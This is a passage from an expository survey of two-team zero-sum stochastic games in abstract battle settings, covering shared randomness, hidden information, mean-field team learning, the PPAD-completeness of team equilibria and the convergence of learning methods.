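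Units that act on their own can get the same result from a shared random seed. Before the battle, the designer loads the same secret number into every unit, and each unit feeds it into the same random number generator, so their draws agree at every step without radio traffic. Brice and colleagues' example of a system without shared randomness is a set of components programmed together and then shipped apart, but a seed installed before shipping would give them shared randomness. Garrido-Merchán points out that some learning methods for games that are not zero-sum produce correlated policies that need a shared seed when the agents run, so the seed has to be deployed with the agents, not just used in training.

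The seed must stay secret. Farina suggests that teammates could seed their generators from a common clock, but the enemy can also read the time, and the guarantee assumes that it knows the team's policy, including how the policy turns the time into random numbers. A clock alone therefore can't keep the seed secret. If Red captures a unit and reads its seed, Red can predict every shot, and Blue's value falls to $-0.909$, far below the $-0.189$ that separate agents can guarantee without a shared seed. Assuming that any leak happens before the battle and Blue never notices it, a shared seed is still better than none if the chance of a leak is below about 41%.

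Jamming need not matter to units that already share a random seed and can keep count of the steps. Under the approach in Farina's lecture, units that rely on a radio link for their shared coin would play the team-maxmin equilibrium once the link is gone. *Communication Requirements for Generating Correlated Random Variables* (2008) studies an intermediate case, a repeated game in which one teammate can send the other secret messages at a limited rate, so the team may have to alternate between more and less correlated play. In the toy battle, one secret bit per step restores the commander's value. Suppose the link works in a random half of the steps, and both agents know when. If Red knows too, perhaps because it does the jamming, Blue wins 3/8 of its steps on average and the value is about 0.087. If Red cannot tell, the agents can use the state of the link as a shared secret. They both fire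 at target 1 when the link works and at target 2 when it does not, and they get the full 0.323 without sending any messages.

A source of shared randomness, which Brice and colleagues call a die in *Dicey Games*, may connect only part of a team. They consider three agents who win if all three choose the same side of a coin as their opponent.

| Who shares secret randomness | Guaranteed chance of winning |
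|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.125 |
| One pair | 0.25 |
| Each pair has its own die | 0.278 |
| All three | 0.5 |

In the third case, each agent sees two of the three dice, which produce numbers between 0 and 1. It chooses heads if both numbers are at least 0.347, and tails otherwise. Three links between pairs of teammates are therefore only slightly better than one, while a single signal that reaches every teammate doubles the chance.

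Teams are harder to model when agents don't know who their teammates are. In *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023) defend the agent-level Nash equilibrium for situations in which agents cannot know in advance who shares their interests, or in which the source of randomness is unreliable, missing or visible to the enemy. One of their examples is a group of defenders who protect the same targets without coordinating. They do not consider any one equilibrium concept right for all two-team games. Even an agent-level equilibrium may assume too much, because it requires each agent's policy to be a best response to the others'. There is no particular reason to expect this of two vehicles from different manufacturers that meet for the first time in battle.

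The designer must also decide how much coordination to expect from the enemy. Liu and colleagues recommend assuming that the opposing team can switch to any joint policy, since a policy that withstands this also withstands a less organised enemy. Blue's guarantee is the same whether or not Red's agents share a random signal, because once Blue's policy is fixed and known, Red has a deterministic best response, and its agents need only agree on it.

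All of these concepts except the agent-level Nash equilibrium assume that teammates have identical rewards. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) shows that the computed equilibrium can be unstable when teammates' rewards differ, and proposes a "co-opetition equilibrium" for teams whose members correlate their actions but have different rewards. The heroes in OpenAI's Rerun experiment were such a team, with rewards that differed because their team spirit never reached 1.

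## Agents that see only part of the battlefield

The models so far let every agent see the whole state. In most battles an agent sees only its surroundings and has to act on what it has observed. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, define such a game for two teams. States, joint actions and opposed rewards work as before, but at step $t$ agent $j$ receives only an observation

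$$o^j_t = h^j_t(s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, b_{t-1},\, w^j_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_{t-1}$ and $b_{t-1}$ are the two teams' last joint actions, and $w^j_t$ is random noise. The agent's information $I^j_t$ consists of its own past observations and actions, plus any of the other agents' that the rules reveal to it. Its policy $\pi^j_t(a^j \mid I^j_t)$ gives a probability for each action based on that information. The game lasts a fixed number of steps, and teammates randomise independently.

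### A scouting example

Suppose Blue has a scout and an assault unit, and wants to get the assault unit through the mountains. There are two passes, and a landslide has closed one of them. Each is equally likely to be the open one.

1. The scout sees which pass is open. Nobody else does.
2. Fog covers both passes. The scout moves to the left or the right hill, in full view of everyone.
3. The assault unit enters a pass. Blue scores 1 if the unit gets through and 0 if it does not.

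The scout sees fog in step 2, so if its policy depends only on its latest observation, it has to behave the same way whichever pass is open. The assault unit gets through half the time. If the scout remembers step 1, it can go left for pass 1 and right for pass 2, and the unit always gets through. In an MDP the current state is enough for an optimal policy, but an observation can leave out something the agent saw earlier and still needs.

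The scout's move means nothing unless the assault unit knows the scout's policy. Suppose that enemy fire drives the scout to the left hill in a third of the cases in which pass 2 is open. A move to the left then indicates pass 1 with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/6} = \frac34,$$

so an assault unit that always trusts the signal goes wrong in a quarter of these cases. Learning can cause worse misunderstandings. If an update to the scout's policy swaps the meanings of left and right, the success rate falls from 100% to 0 until the assault unit adapts.

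The problem changes if there is also a Red commander who does not know which pass is open, but sees the scout's move and then guards one pass. Blue now needs a pass that is both open and unguarded. If the scout reveals the open pass through a code that Red knows, Red guards it and Blue always fails. More generally, if the move leaves both sides believing that pass 1 is open with probability $q$, Blue can guarantee a success rate of only $q(1-q)$. This is highest at $q = 1/2$, so the scout should reveal nothing, and Blue then gets through a quarter of the time.

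A secret coin flip shared by the two Blue agents would double that. They could use it to decide whether "left" means pass 1 or pass 2, so the assault unit would know which pass is open while Red learned nothing. Blue would then succeed half the time, which is its value in the correlated team-maxmin equilibrium. Blue also gets 1/2 without the coin if Red has to commit first, because Blue can choose its code after seeing Red's rule for guarding the passes. The duality gap without a shared secret is therefore 1/4.

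### Coordinators who see only common information

To choose well, the assault unit has to reason about what the scout saw, and in a longer battle the scout would have to reason about what the assault unit had concluded. The common-information method avoids this chain of guesses by giving each team a fictitious coordinator. In a problem with a single team, the coordinator sees whatever all teammates know. With two opposing teams, Kartik and colleagues define common information as what every agent on both sides knows. The method goes as follows:

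1. Split each agent's information into the common part and a private part. In the example, the scout's move is common and its sighting is private.
2. At each step, each coordinator gives every agent on its team a *prescription*, a rule that turns private information into probabilities over actions. For example, "go left if you saw that pass 1 is open, otherwise go right" is a prescription for the scout. The coordinator does not need to know what the scout saw.
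3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information and draws an action.
4. Both coordinators update a shared belief, which is a probability distribution over the state and everyone's private information. They can do this by Bayes' rule because they see the common information and all past prescriptions.
5. Working backwards from the last step, compute what each belief is worth.

For Blue, the last of these calculations is

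$$V_t(\beta) = \max_{\gamma}\,\min_{\delta}\;\Big\{\, r_t(\beta,\gamma,\delta) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(\beta')\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the shared belief, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the two teams' prescriptions, $r_t$ is Blue's expected reward for the step, and $\beta'$ is the next belief. The belief takes the place of the state in Shapley's equation. A second calculation puts the minimum first.

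The coordinators' game is not quite the original one, because each coordinator sees the other's past prescriptions. Let $\underline V$ be what Blue gets in the original game by committing first and $\overline V$ what it gets when Red commits first. Let $\underline V_c$ and $\overline V_c$ be the same quantities for the coordinators. Kartik and colleagues prove that

$$\underline V \;\le\; \underline V_c \;\le\; \overline V_c \;\le\; \overline V.$$

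So Blue cannot guarantee more than $\underline V_c$, and Red cannot guarantee keeping Blue below $\overline V_c$. All four numbers are equal if the original game has a team-level Nash equilibrium.

The converse fails in the scouting example, where the four numbers are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The coordinators' game has a value because Red's coordinator sees Blue's code before choosing which pass to guard, even when Red has committed to its strategy first. In the original game, Red does not see the code before choosing. So the two computed bounds can agree even when the original game has no value.

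The method finds Blue's best guarantee exactly, along with a policy that achieves it, when only Blue's prescriptions affect how the shared belief changes. That condition holds if all Red agents have the same information and every Blue agent has it too, as in the scouting example. It also holds if Red's private observations become public one step later. If nobody has private information, the method solves both teams' problems. In the toy battle, for instance, a prescription is a list of firing probabilities, and the two calculations give the earlier values of $-0.189$ and $0.323$.

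An agent can sometimes help its team by sharing information even when the opponent sees it. Kartik and colleagues computed approximate policies for a game in which one of two sites is vulnerable. One agent knows which, and its teammate can defend one site, but the attacker sees the informed agent's signals. The attacker can strike both sites, which does little damage if the defender is at the vulnerable one, or strike only one. Striking only the vulnerable site does heavy damage wherever the defender is, but striking only the other puts the attacker out of action for a while. When the defender and attacker think both sites are equally likely to be vulnerable, the informed agent's signals depend strongly on which site it is. When they believe there is a 72% chance that a particular site is vulnerable, the signals are nearly the same whichever site it is, since more information would mainly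 help the attacker.

That game has one hidden fact with two possible values. In larger games the number of possible prescriptions becomes unmanageable, because each prescription has to cover every private history an agent might have. An agent that has made ten yes-or-no observations could have any of 1,024 histories. If it has eight actions, there are $8^{1024}$ deterministic prescriptions for it, a number with 925 digits, and the coordinator has to choose one for every teammate.

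### Replacing a large team by its distribution

If a team's agents are interchangeable, the coordinator needs to know only how many are in each situation. Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games between Mean-Field Teams*, use this to simplify battles between large teams. They describe each team by its distribution, the share of its agents in each individual state, such as a position on a map. Their model makes four assumptions:

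- All agents on a team have the same possible states and actions and follow the same rules.
- What happens to an agent depends on its own state and action and on the two distributions. The team reward depends only on the distributions.
- A small change in either distribution changes the transition probabilities and the reward by at most a proportional amount.
- Every agent knows its own state and both distributions exactly.

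The distributions are then the common information, and an agent's own state is its private information. Blue's coordinator looks at the two distributions, $\mu$ for Blue and $\nu$ for Red, and gives all its agents the same prescription $\pi(u \mid x)$, the probability of action $u$ in state $x$. In an infinitely large team, chance averages out and the next distribution is certain:

$$\mu'(x') = \sum_x \mu(x) \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\, f(x' \mid x,u,\mu,\nu),$$

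where $f$ is the probability that an agent moves from $x$ to $x'$. Choosing a prescription therefore amounts to choosing the next distribution from those within reach. The battle becomes a game between two coordinators whose state is the pair $(\mu,\nu)$, however many agents there are.

In Guan and colleagues' small example, two Blue agents try to move from one location to another, and each succeeds with probability 0.625. The probability that both arrive is 39%, that only one arrives is 47%, and that neither arrives is 14%. In an infinite team, exactly 62.5% would arrive. With 100 agents, the share that arrives typically differs from this by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 agents by about 0.5.

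Identical prescriptions might seem to underestimate an enemy whose agents can all behave differently. Guan and colleagues show that the difference is small in a large team. Suppose that 60 of 100 Red agents in one place always go left and 40 always go right. If each agent instead goes left with probability 0.6, the resulting distribution is nearly the same. In general, some identical policy comes within an expected distance of

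$$\frac{|X|}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

of whatever distribution a team of $N$ agents produces, where $|X|$ is the number of individual states. The distance is the share of agents that would have to change state to turn one distribution into the other.

From this they prove that Blue's policy from the infinite game is near-optimal in the finite one. Even if the enemy's agents all use different policies, Blue's worst-case result with this policy is within order $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the best result it can guarantee, where $N$ is now the size of the smaller team. Making both teams four times as large halves this bound.

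The theorem shows that the error vanishes as teams grow, but the constants in its bound are too large to give a useful estimate for a battle of 100 against 100. On a four-by-four grid where agents can be active or inactive, there are up to 32 individual states, so the distance bound for 100 agents is 1.6. No distance can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for teams of 256 agents or fewer. The proof also uses a limit on how strongly the value responds to a change in the distributions, and this limit at least doubles with every remaining step. Over 20 steps, it exceeds two million times the corresponding limit for the reward.

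Large teams are also predictable. If 1,000 agents each choose between two targets by flipping their own coins, about 500 fire at each, and there is almost no chance that the team masses on one target. As in the toy battle, it can therefore matter which team commits first, and Guan and colleagues give an example in which the order changes the coordinators' result.

### Learning to fight with 100 agents a side

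Guan and colleagues solved their examples by dividing the possible distributions into a grid, which is impractical when each agent can be in many states. In *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025) use neural networks instead. Their method, MF-MAPPO, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. All agents on a team share one actor network, which receives the acting agent's state and both teams' distributions. The team's critic receives only the distributions, so neither network grows with the number of agents.

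They first tested it on a version of rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 agents per team and a known value. All Blue agents start at rock and all Red agents at paper. At each step an agent can stay or move one place along the cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If a share $x$ of Blue moves to paper and a share $y$ of Red moves to scissors, Blue's average payoff after the first move is

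$$x + 2y - 3xy - 1.$$

Blue can secure $-1/3$ by choosing $x = 2/3$, and Red can keep Blue from doing better by choosing $y = 1/3$. Both teams can then spread evenly over the three places, after which neither can gain more. MF-MAPPO scored $-0.331$, close to $-1/3$. Three adaptations of standard PPO methods also came close, scoring between $-0.313$ and $-0.342$. DDPG-MFTG, an earlier method for large teams, scored $3.774$ and took about 61 hours to train, compared with a little over two hours for MF-MAPPO.

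In the battlefield experiments, 100 Blue agents try to reach a target on a four-by-four grid while 100 Red agents try to stop them. The team with the larger share of its agents in a cell can deactivate enemy agents there. If 10% of Red and 5% of Blue are in the same cell, each Blue agent there is deactivated with probability 0.75 per step. If the shares are reversed, each Red agent there is deactivated with probability 0.25. Blue's reward is 100 times any increase in the share of its agents that are active on the target, so the scores below, averaged over ten random seeds, are roughly the percentage of Blue agents that reach it.

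| Red trained with | Blue: MF-IPPO | Blue: MAPPO-PS | Blue: MAPPO-CC | Blue: DDPG-MFTG | Blue: MF-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-IPPO | 61.5 | 73.9 | 70.6 | 0 | 86.3 |
| MAPPO-PS | 55.8 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 0 | 86.2 |
| MAPPO-CC | 51.6 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 0 | 82.6 |
| DDPG-MFTG | 65.3 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 0 | 86.0 |
| MF-MAPPO | 36.1 | 54.4 | 62.0 | 0 | 76.3 |

The adapted PPO methods, MF-IPPO, MAPPO-PS and MAPPO-CC, differ mainly in the inputs to their critics. MF-MAPPO is the best attacker against every defender. It is also the best choice for defending against any attacker that ever reaches the target.

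MF-MAPPO's measured advantage depends heavily on the baseline. In an earlier version of the work, Jeloka and colleagues compared it only with DDPG-MFTG and reported up to ten times the reward in attack. They observed that DDPG-MFTG's agents often stood still. Against the best defenders in the table, MF-MAPPO has a smaller but still substantial lead over the next-best attacker, 76 to 62. These matches also don't include a challenger trained to beat MF-MAPPO, like those in Littman's soccer test.

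On an eight-by-eight map with two targets, Jeloka and colleagues ran only MF-MAPPO and judged its play by eye. In one battle, Blue advanced on one target, drew Red towards it and then switched to the other. Agents with the same policy can divide up tasks in this way because they are in different places and the policy's output depends on position.

### Estimating the enemy's distribution

Assuming that agents know the enemy's exact distribution is a strong assumption for a battle, and Jeloka and colleagues also tested a version without it. Each agent saw only the enemies in its own cell. In each round of communication, agents averaged their estimates of the distribution with those from neighbouring cells, then corrected the result to match what they could see. The agents trained with the exact distributions and used estimates only in play, a form of centralised training with decentralised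 execution. Training penalised policies that reacted sharply to changes in the distributions, so that small errors in the estimates would not change an agent's behaviour much.

They prove that the resulting change in reward is at most proportional to the estimation error, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the experiment, the average change was 4.6 with three rounds of communication per step, 5.0 with five, 4.7 with ten and 4.5 with twelve. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, so these figures do not show that more communication helped, although it did make the results less variable. The method also needs an unbroken chain of communication linking all the cells a team occupies, which an enemy could cut by jamming.

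The requirement that agents be identical is easier to relax. A designer can include an agent's type in its individual state, so that tanks and infantry follow different rules, though this increases the number of states. This works if there are many agents of each type, but not for a single scout or commander whose choice can decide the battle, because one agent's effect on the distributions approaches zero as the team grows.

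Knowing the distributions also makes partial observation much less difficult. When the distributions are known exactly, Blue can hide its intentions but not the position of a reserve force. The scouting example does not fit the model, because only one agent has seen that the pass is open, and counts of agents don't reveal this.

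## How hard an equilibrium is to compute

Nash's theorem guarantees an agent-level equilibrium in every finite game, but it gives no fast way to find one. Symmetry and a little algebra were enough to find one in the toy battle. Most battles need an algorithm, and the problem becomes much harder when a side goes from one agent to two.

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size $n$. When $n$ is 100, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves.

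### Problems that always have a solution

An equilibrium always exists, and anyone can check a proposed one quickly by testing each agent's alternatives. Researchers classify such search problems by the reason a solution must exist.

A problem in PPAD always has a solution because a path with a beginning must also have an end. Suppose a maze has $2^n$ rooms, each with at most one way in and one way out. A short program gives the neighbours of any room, and you start in a room with a way out but no way in. The task is to find the end of this path, or either end of any other path. Walking along the path always works, but it may take up to $2^n$ steps. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) gives the formal version, called End-of-the-Line. PPAD consists of the problems that a polynomial-time translation can turn into End-of-the-Line.

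In another class, PLS, a solution exists because a path that always goes downhill in a finite landscape must end. CLS contains the problems for which both reasons apply. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLS through a maze in which every room also has a number, and the numbers rise along each path. These numbers can only help the searcher, so CLS problems are no harder than the hardest ones in PPAD, and researchers believe they are easier.

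A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. CLS-complete is defined the same way for the class CLS. Nobody has proved that either class contains problems outside P, but *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) cites results from cryptography as evidence that both do.

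### From one agent a side to two

Most of the results concern approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. One reason is that the probabilities in an exact equilibrium may be irrational, so they cannot be written as fractions. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents play against one, each agent has two actions, and there is only one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, one teammate plays its first action with probability $(3-\sqrt3)/6 \approx 0.211$.

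| Who plays | Finding an agent-level Nash equilibrium | Precision $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| One agent against one | In P | Exact |
| A team against one adversary | CLS-complete, even for two against one | Exponentially small |
| A team against several adversaries who do not interact with one another (polymatrix games) | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Two teams of two or more | PPAD-complete, even for two against two | Inverse polynomial |
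| Two players with arbitrary payoffs | PPAD-complete | Inverse polynomial |

In a polymatrix game, each agent's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate games with each of the others.

In the table's last column, an exponentially small $\varepsilon$ is one like $2^{-n}$, and an inverse-polynomial one is like $1/n^2$. The CLS results make it unlikely that any algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of digits of precision, but slower algorithms, whose running time grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, exist for both CLS rows. Hollender and colleagues' algorithm for non-interacting adversaries takes time that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so each further decimal digit takes 100 times as long. When both teams have two or more agents, even this slower kind of algorithm cannot exist unless PPAD equals P.

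Researchers settled the single-adversary case in stages. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, proved that computing an equilibrium in this case is in CLS. An earlier theorem by Babichenko and Rubinstein implied that it is CLS-hard, but only for large teams. Two teammates with no adversary can find an equilibrium by picking the best entry in their payoff table, so it was unclear whether the problem would be hard for two teammates against one adversary.

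The 2025 proof for two against one starts from the problem of finding an equilibrium in which two players with the same payoffs use the same mixed strategy. Ghosh and Hollender had shown that this problem is CLS-complete. Anagnostides and colleagues add an adversary who can bet on any difference between the two strategies. If one teammate plays an action more often than the other, the adversary bets on that action and wins. The teammates can avoid this loss by playing alike, and the adversary then almost always chooses a neutral action that does not affect the original game. An equilibrium of the three-agent game therefore gives an approximate solution to the original problem.

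The complexity of computing an equilibrium between two teams remained open until June 2026, when *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) independently proved PPAD-hardness at the same time. Both proofs cover polymatrix games with two agents on each team. Computing an equilibrium in two-team zero-sum games is therefore as hard, in this sense, as in games with arbitrary payoffs, even though two-team games have only two opposed interests.

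### Why linear programming stops working

When each team has a commander, the unknowns are the probabilities of joint actions, and a team's payoff is linear in them. Averaging two plans therefore gives a plan at least as good as the worse of the two. Linear programming relies on this property, called convexity.

Separate agents lose it. Take one step of the toy battle, and let Red shield target 1 with probability $s$. Blue's chance of winning is

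$$(1-s)\,p_1p_2 + s\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the agents' probabilities of firing at target 1. If $s = 1/2$, Blue wins half the time when both agents always fire at target 1, and also when both always fire at target 2. Halfway between these two plans, each agent picks either target with probability 1/2, and Blue wins only a quarter of the time. The formula is linear in $p_1$ alone and in $p_2$ alone, so each agent can easily find its own best response. The product $p_1p_2$ is what breaks convexity for the team.

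If the enemy is a single agent, the payoff is still linear in the enemy's probabilities, though not in the team's. Anagnostides and colleagues used this in their 2023 proof. The team gradually improves a smoothed version of its worst-case payoff, which corresponds to the rising number in the CLS maze. When the improvement stops, a linear program finds a strategy for the enemy that completes the equilibrium.

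The last step fails with a second enemy agent, because the linear program would then return probabilities for the enemy team's joint actions, which agents who randomise separately usually cannot produce. Bernasconi and Castiglioni conclude that the difficulty is fundamental for general smooth functions. Descending on one function always makes measurable progress, since its value falls. When one side descends while the other climbs, there is no such measure of progress, and the process can cycle.

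### How the 2026 proof works

The proof turns PureCircuit, a PPAD-complete puzzle, into a battle, so that anyone who finds an equilibrium of the battle can read off a solution to the puzzle. The puzzle is a network of logic gates whose wires may form loops. Every node must get the value 0, 1 or "undetermined". A NOR gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either is 1. A PURIFY gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to both its outputs, and if its input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

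For each node, one team controls a list of probabilities $x$ and the other controls a list $y$. The node counts as 1 if the squared distance between the lists is large, and as 0 if it is small. A squared distance contains terms like $x^2$, which cannot occur in a game because an agent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore give a teammate a copy $x'$ and use the product $xx'$ instead. As in the 2025 proof, a copy gadget keeps $x'$ aligned with $x$ by letting an opponent gain from any difference.

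The gates are small games too. In a NOR gate, one agent chooses among three actions. Each of the first two gives a high reward if the corresponding input is 1 and a penalty if it is 0, while the third gives a reward of roughly zero and switches the output on. So the agent prefers the third action exactly when both inputs are 0. In a PURIFY gate, two agents compare the input with a lower and a higher threshold. An undetermined input can be close to one threshold but not to both, so at least one agent makes a clear choice.

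The hard part is making the node's two lists follow the gate's output. A game with arbitrary payoffs can reward one player for imitating another, but in a zero-sum game any such reward also gives the other side a reason to escape. The team-game proof adopts Bernasconi and Castiglioni's solution, which is to embed a second PPAD-hard problem, a linear variational inequality, in every node. A linear formula turns a list of numbers between 0 and 1 into a push up or down on each number. The task is to find a list where every number either has almost no push on it or is already about as far as it can go in the direction of its push. If a node should be 1 but its two lists stay close together, those lists give a solution to the embedded problem. An equilibrium therefore solves either the circuit or the embedded problem, and both are PPAD-hard.

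The proof needs two more steps to reduce the battle to two agents per team. Some payoffs contain products of three teammates' probabilities. The proof rewrites each product as a combination of cubes and approximates each cube $t^3$ by tangent lines. An additional agent has an incentive to pick the tangent closest to the curve at the current $t$, and the resulting payoffs involve only two agents at a time.

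Finally, each of four large agents acts for many small ones by choosing a small agent and an action for it. A side game similar to matching pennies makes the large agent spread its choices evenly among the small agents, since an opponent gains by guessing which one it favours. Copy gadgets again keep the two large agents on each team aligned. Bernasconi and colleagues instead split each team's small agents into two groups, so that no two agents in a group interact, and give each group its own large agent.

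The games this construction produces look nothing like a battle. If the hidden problem has $n$ unknowns, the proof uses $n^{16}$ copies of it in every node and a precision finer than $n^{-39}$. At $n = 10$, that is $10^{16}$ copies and 39 decimal places. Both numbers are polynomial in $n$, which is enough for the theorem.

### What this means for combat

A battle that ends after one step is a stochastic game with a single active state, so an algorithm that quickly found agent-level equilibria in all two-team stochastic games would also do so in these one-step games. No solver or training method can do this unless PPAD equals P, and adding states, movement or hidden information cannot make the general problem easier. Kalogiannis and colleagues had already found that several natural learning methods fail in two-against-two games, and the theorem is a possible explanation.

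The large number of joint actions is a separate problem, because finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when the algorithm receives the whole payoff table. For two teams of two with ten actions per agent, that table has only 10,000 entries.

Neural networks can make an equilibrium hard to compute again, even for a team with a commander, because the payoff is not linear in a network's parameters. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) covers algorithms that can only evaluate a smooth function and its gradient. It proves that any such algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ or in the number of parameters to find a point where neither side can improve to first order, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the problem is CLS-hard even with one parameter on each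 side. These proofs use worst-case functions, and the payoff of a trained network may be much better behaved.

These theorems concern the hardest games in a class, so a particular battle may still be easy to solve, as the toy battle is. The 2026 theorem also requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink as the game grows. A fixed precision may be more relevant for battles, because a designer may be content if no agent can raise its team's win rate by more than one percentage point. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether every fixed precision can be achieved in polynomial time in team games. Rubinstein showed in 2016, under a plausible assumption, that this is impossible for some fixed precisions in games with arbitrary payoffs.

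### The cost of the other equilibrium concepts

Letting teammates share a secret random signal can make an equilibrium much easier to compute. Two teams of two with ten actions per agent then play a 100-by-100 matrix game, which a linear program solves in polynomial time. Without the signals, the same four agents face a PPAD-complete problem. The advantage shrinks for large teams because the matrix grows exponentially with the number of agents. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a proof that hidden information can make the problem NP-hard even with shared signals, although efficient algorithms exist when teammates' information differs only to a limited extent.

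An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including all of PPAD. The team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard to compute even against a single adversary, and Hollender and colleagues note that accepting an approximate answer does not help. The difficulty is finding the best equilibrium for the team. Against one adversary, an algorithm can find some approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, but in the toy battle that could be the equilibrium worth $-0.909$ to Blue instead of the one worth $-0.189$.

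A designer who has found one equilibrium may be unable to tell whether a very different one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish two-against-one polymatrix games whose approximate equilibria all lie close together from those with two approximate equilibria that lie far apart.

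## When learning converges to an equilibrium

The hardness theorems rule out a fast method for every two-team game, but a designer only needs one that works for a particular battle. Whether a method does so depends partly on what is supposed to settle down. Papers on learning in games use "convergence" for at least four guarantees:

- The average of all past policies approaches an equilibrium, although the current policies may not.
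- At least one of the policies so far is close to an equilibrium. This is a best-iterate guarantee, and somebody still has to find that policy.
- The current policies approach an equilibrium and stay near it. This is last-iterate convergence.
- The learner approaches a best response whenever its opponent's policy settles down. Some papers call this rationality.

### Circling in matching pennies

Suppose Even and Odd both learn by gradient descent-ascent, which means that each player moves its probability of heads a little in the direction that would currently raise its payoff. Write $p = 1/2 + a$ for Even's probability and $q = 1/2 + b$ for Odd's. Even's payoff is then $4ab$, and with step size $\eta$ the updates are

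$$a' = a + 4\eta\, b, \qquad b' = b - 4\eta\, a.$$

Squaring and adding gives $a'^2 + b'^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(a^2 + b^2)$, so every step takes the players further from the equilibrium.

Let $\eta = 0.025$, and let Even start at $p = 0.6$ and Odd at $q = 0.5$. Their policies circle the equilibrium once every 63 steps, and their distance from it grows by 0.5% per step, so the players never reach a better pair of policies than the one they started with. At the end of the first circle, Even is at 0.637. The averages over that circle are 0.500 for Even and 0.506 for Odd, which is almost exactly the equilibrium. After about 330 steps, Odd shows tails every time, and an opponent who noticed could win a penny a round.

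If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game with one state and finitely many actions. Either of two small changes to the method makes the current policies converge in matching pennies as well. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent estimates the next gradient as twice the latest one minus the previous one, and uses that estimate for the step. Extragradient takes a trial step, then uses the gradient there for the real step. With the same step size, both methods bring the players about 0.5% closer to the equilibrium per step.

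Averages are harder for a team to use. Suppose Blue's agents both fired at target 1 in half of the training steps and both fired at target 2 in the other half. That average of joint actions is the commander's optimal plan. But each agent's own average is to pick each target half the time, and two agents who do this independently win only a quarter of their steps. To reproduce the joint average, they would have to pick the same moment from their training history without Red knowing which. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, point out that V-learning, a well-known family of methods for games with many agents, requires this.

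### One against one: a rate for the current policies

In a stochastic game, the learners usually don't know the gradients and have to estimate them from rewards while the value of every later state is also changing. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) presents a method for two players who learn this way during one long run of play. Each player sees the state, its own action and its own reward, but not the opponent's actions or policy, and the two do not communicate.

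If both players use the method, then with high probability their Nash gap at step $t$ is at most of order

$$\frac{A+B}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}}\left(\frac{L+1}{t+1}\right)^{1/4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions, and $L$ is a bound on travel times between states, explained below. The guarantee holds for all steps at once and for the policies the players are actually using.

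Because the bound shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$, halving it takes $2^4 = 16$ times as many steps. Under the same conditions, the earlier method of Cai and colleagues (2023) had a rate just short of $t^{-1/9}$, so halving its bound took slightly more than $2^9 = 512$ times as many. Two other methods had a rate of $t^{-1/8}$, which requires $2^8 = 256$ times as many steps, but their bounds applied only to the final policies of a run whose length the designer had fixed in advance. A much faster rate under this kind of feedback seems unlikely, since Zhang cites a lower bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ for games with a single state. Players who can see each other's actions can learn faster.

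The difficulty is that each state's matrix game depends on the estimated values of the states that follow it, so the policies are chasing a moving target. Cai and colleagues used one set of value estimates both to average out noise and to define these matrix games. Slow updates kept the target steady but delayed the estimates. Zhang separates the two jobs:

1. The players hold one set of values fixed until they have visited every state at least once.
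2. At each visit, a player adjusts its policy for that state, using the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A penalty called a log barrier keeps every action's probability above zero.
3. Meanwhile a second set of estimates tracks these results quickly.
4. Once the players have visited every state, the first set moves towards the second by a limited amount. The penalty then weakens, but more slowly if the two sets still disagree.

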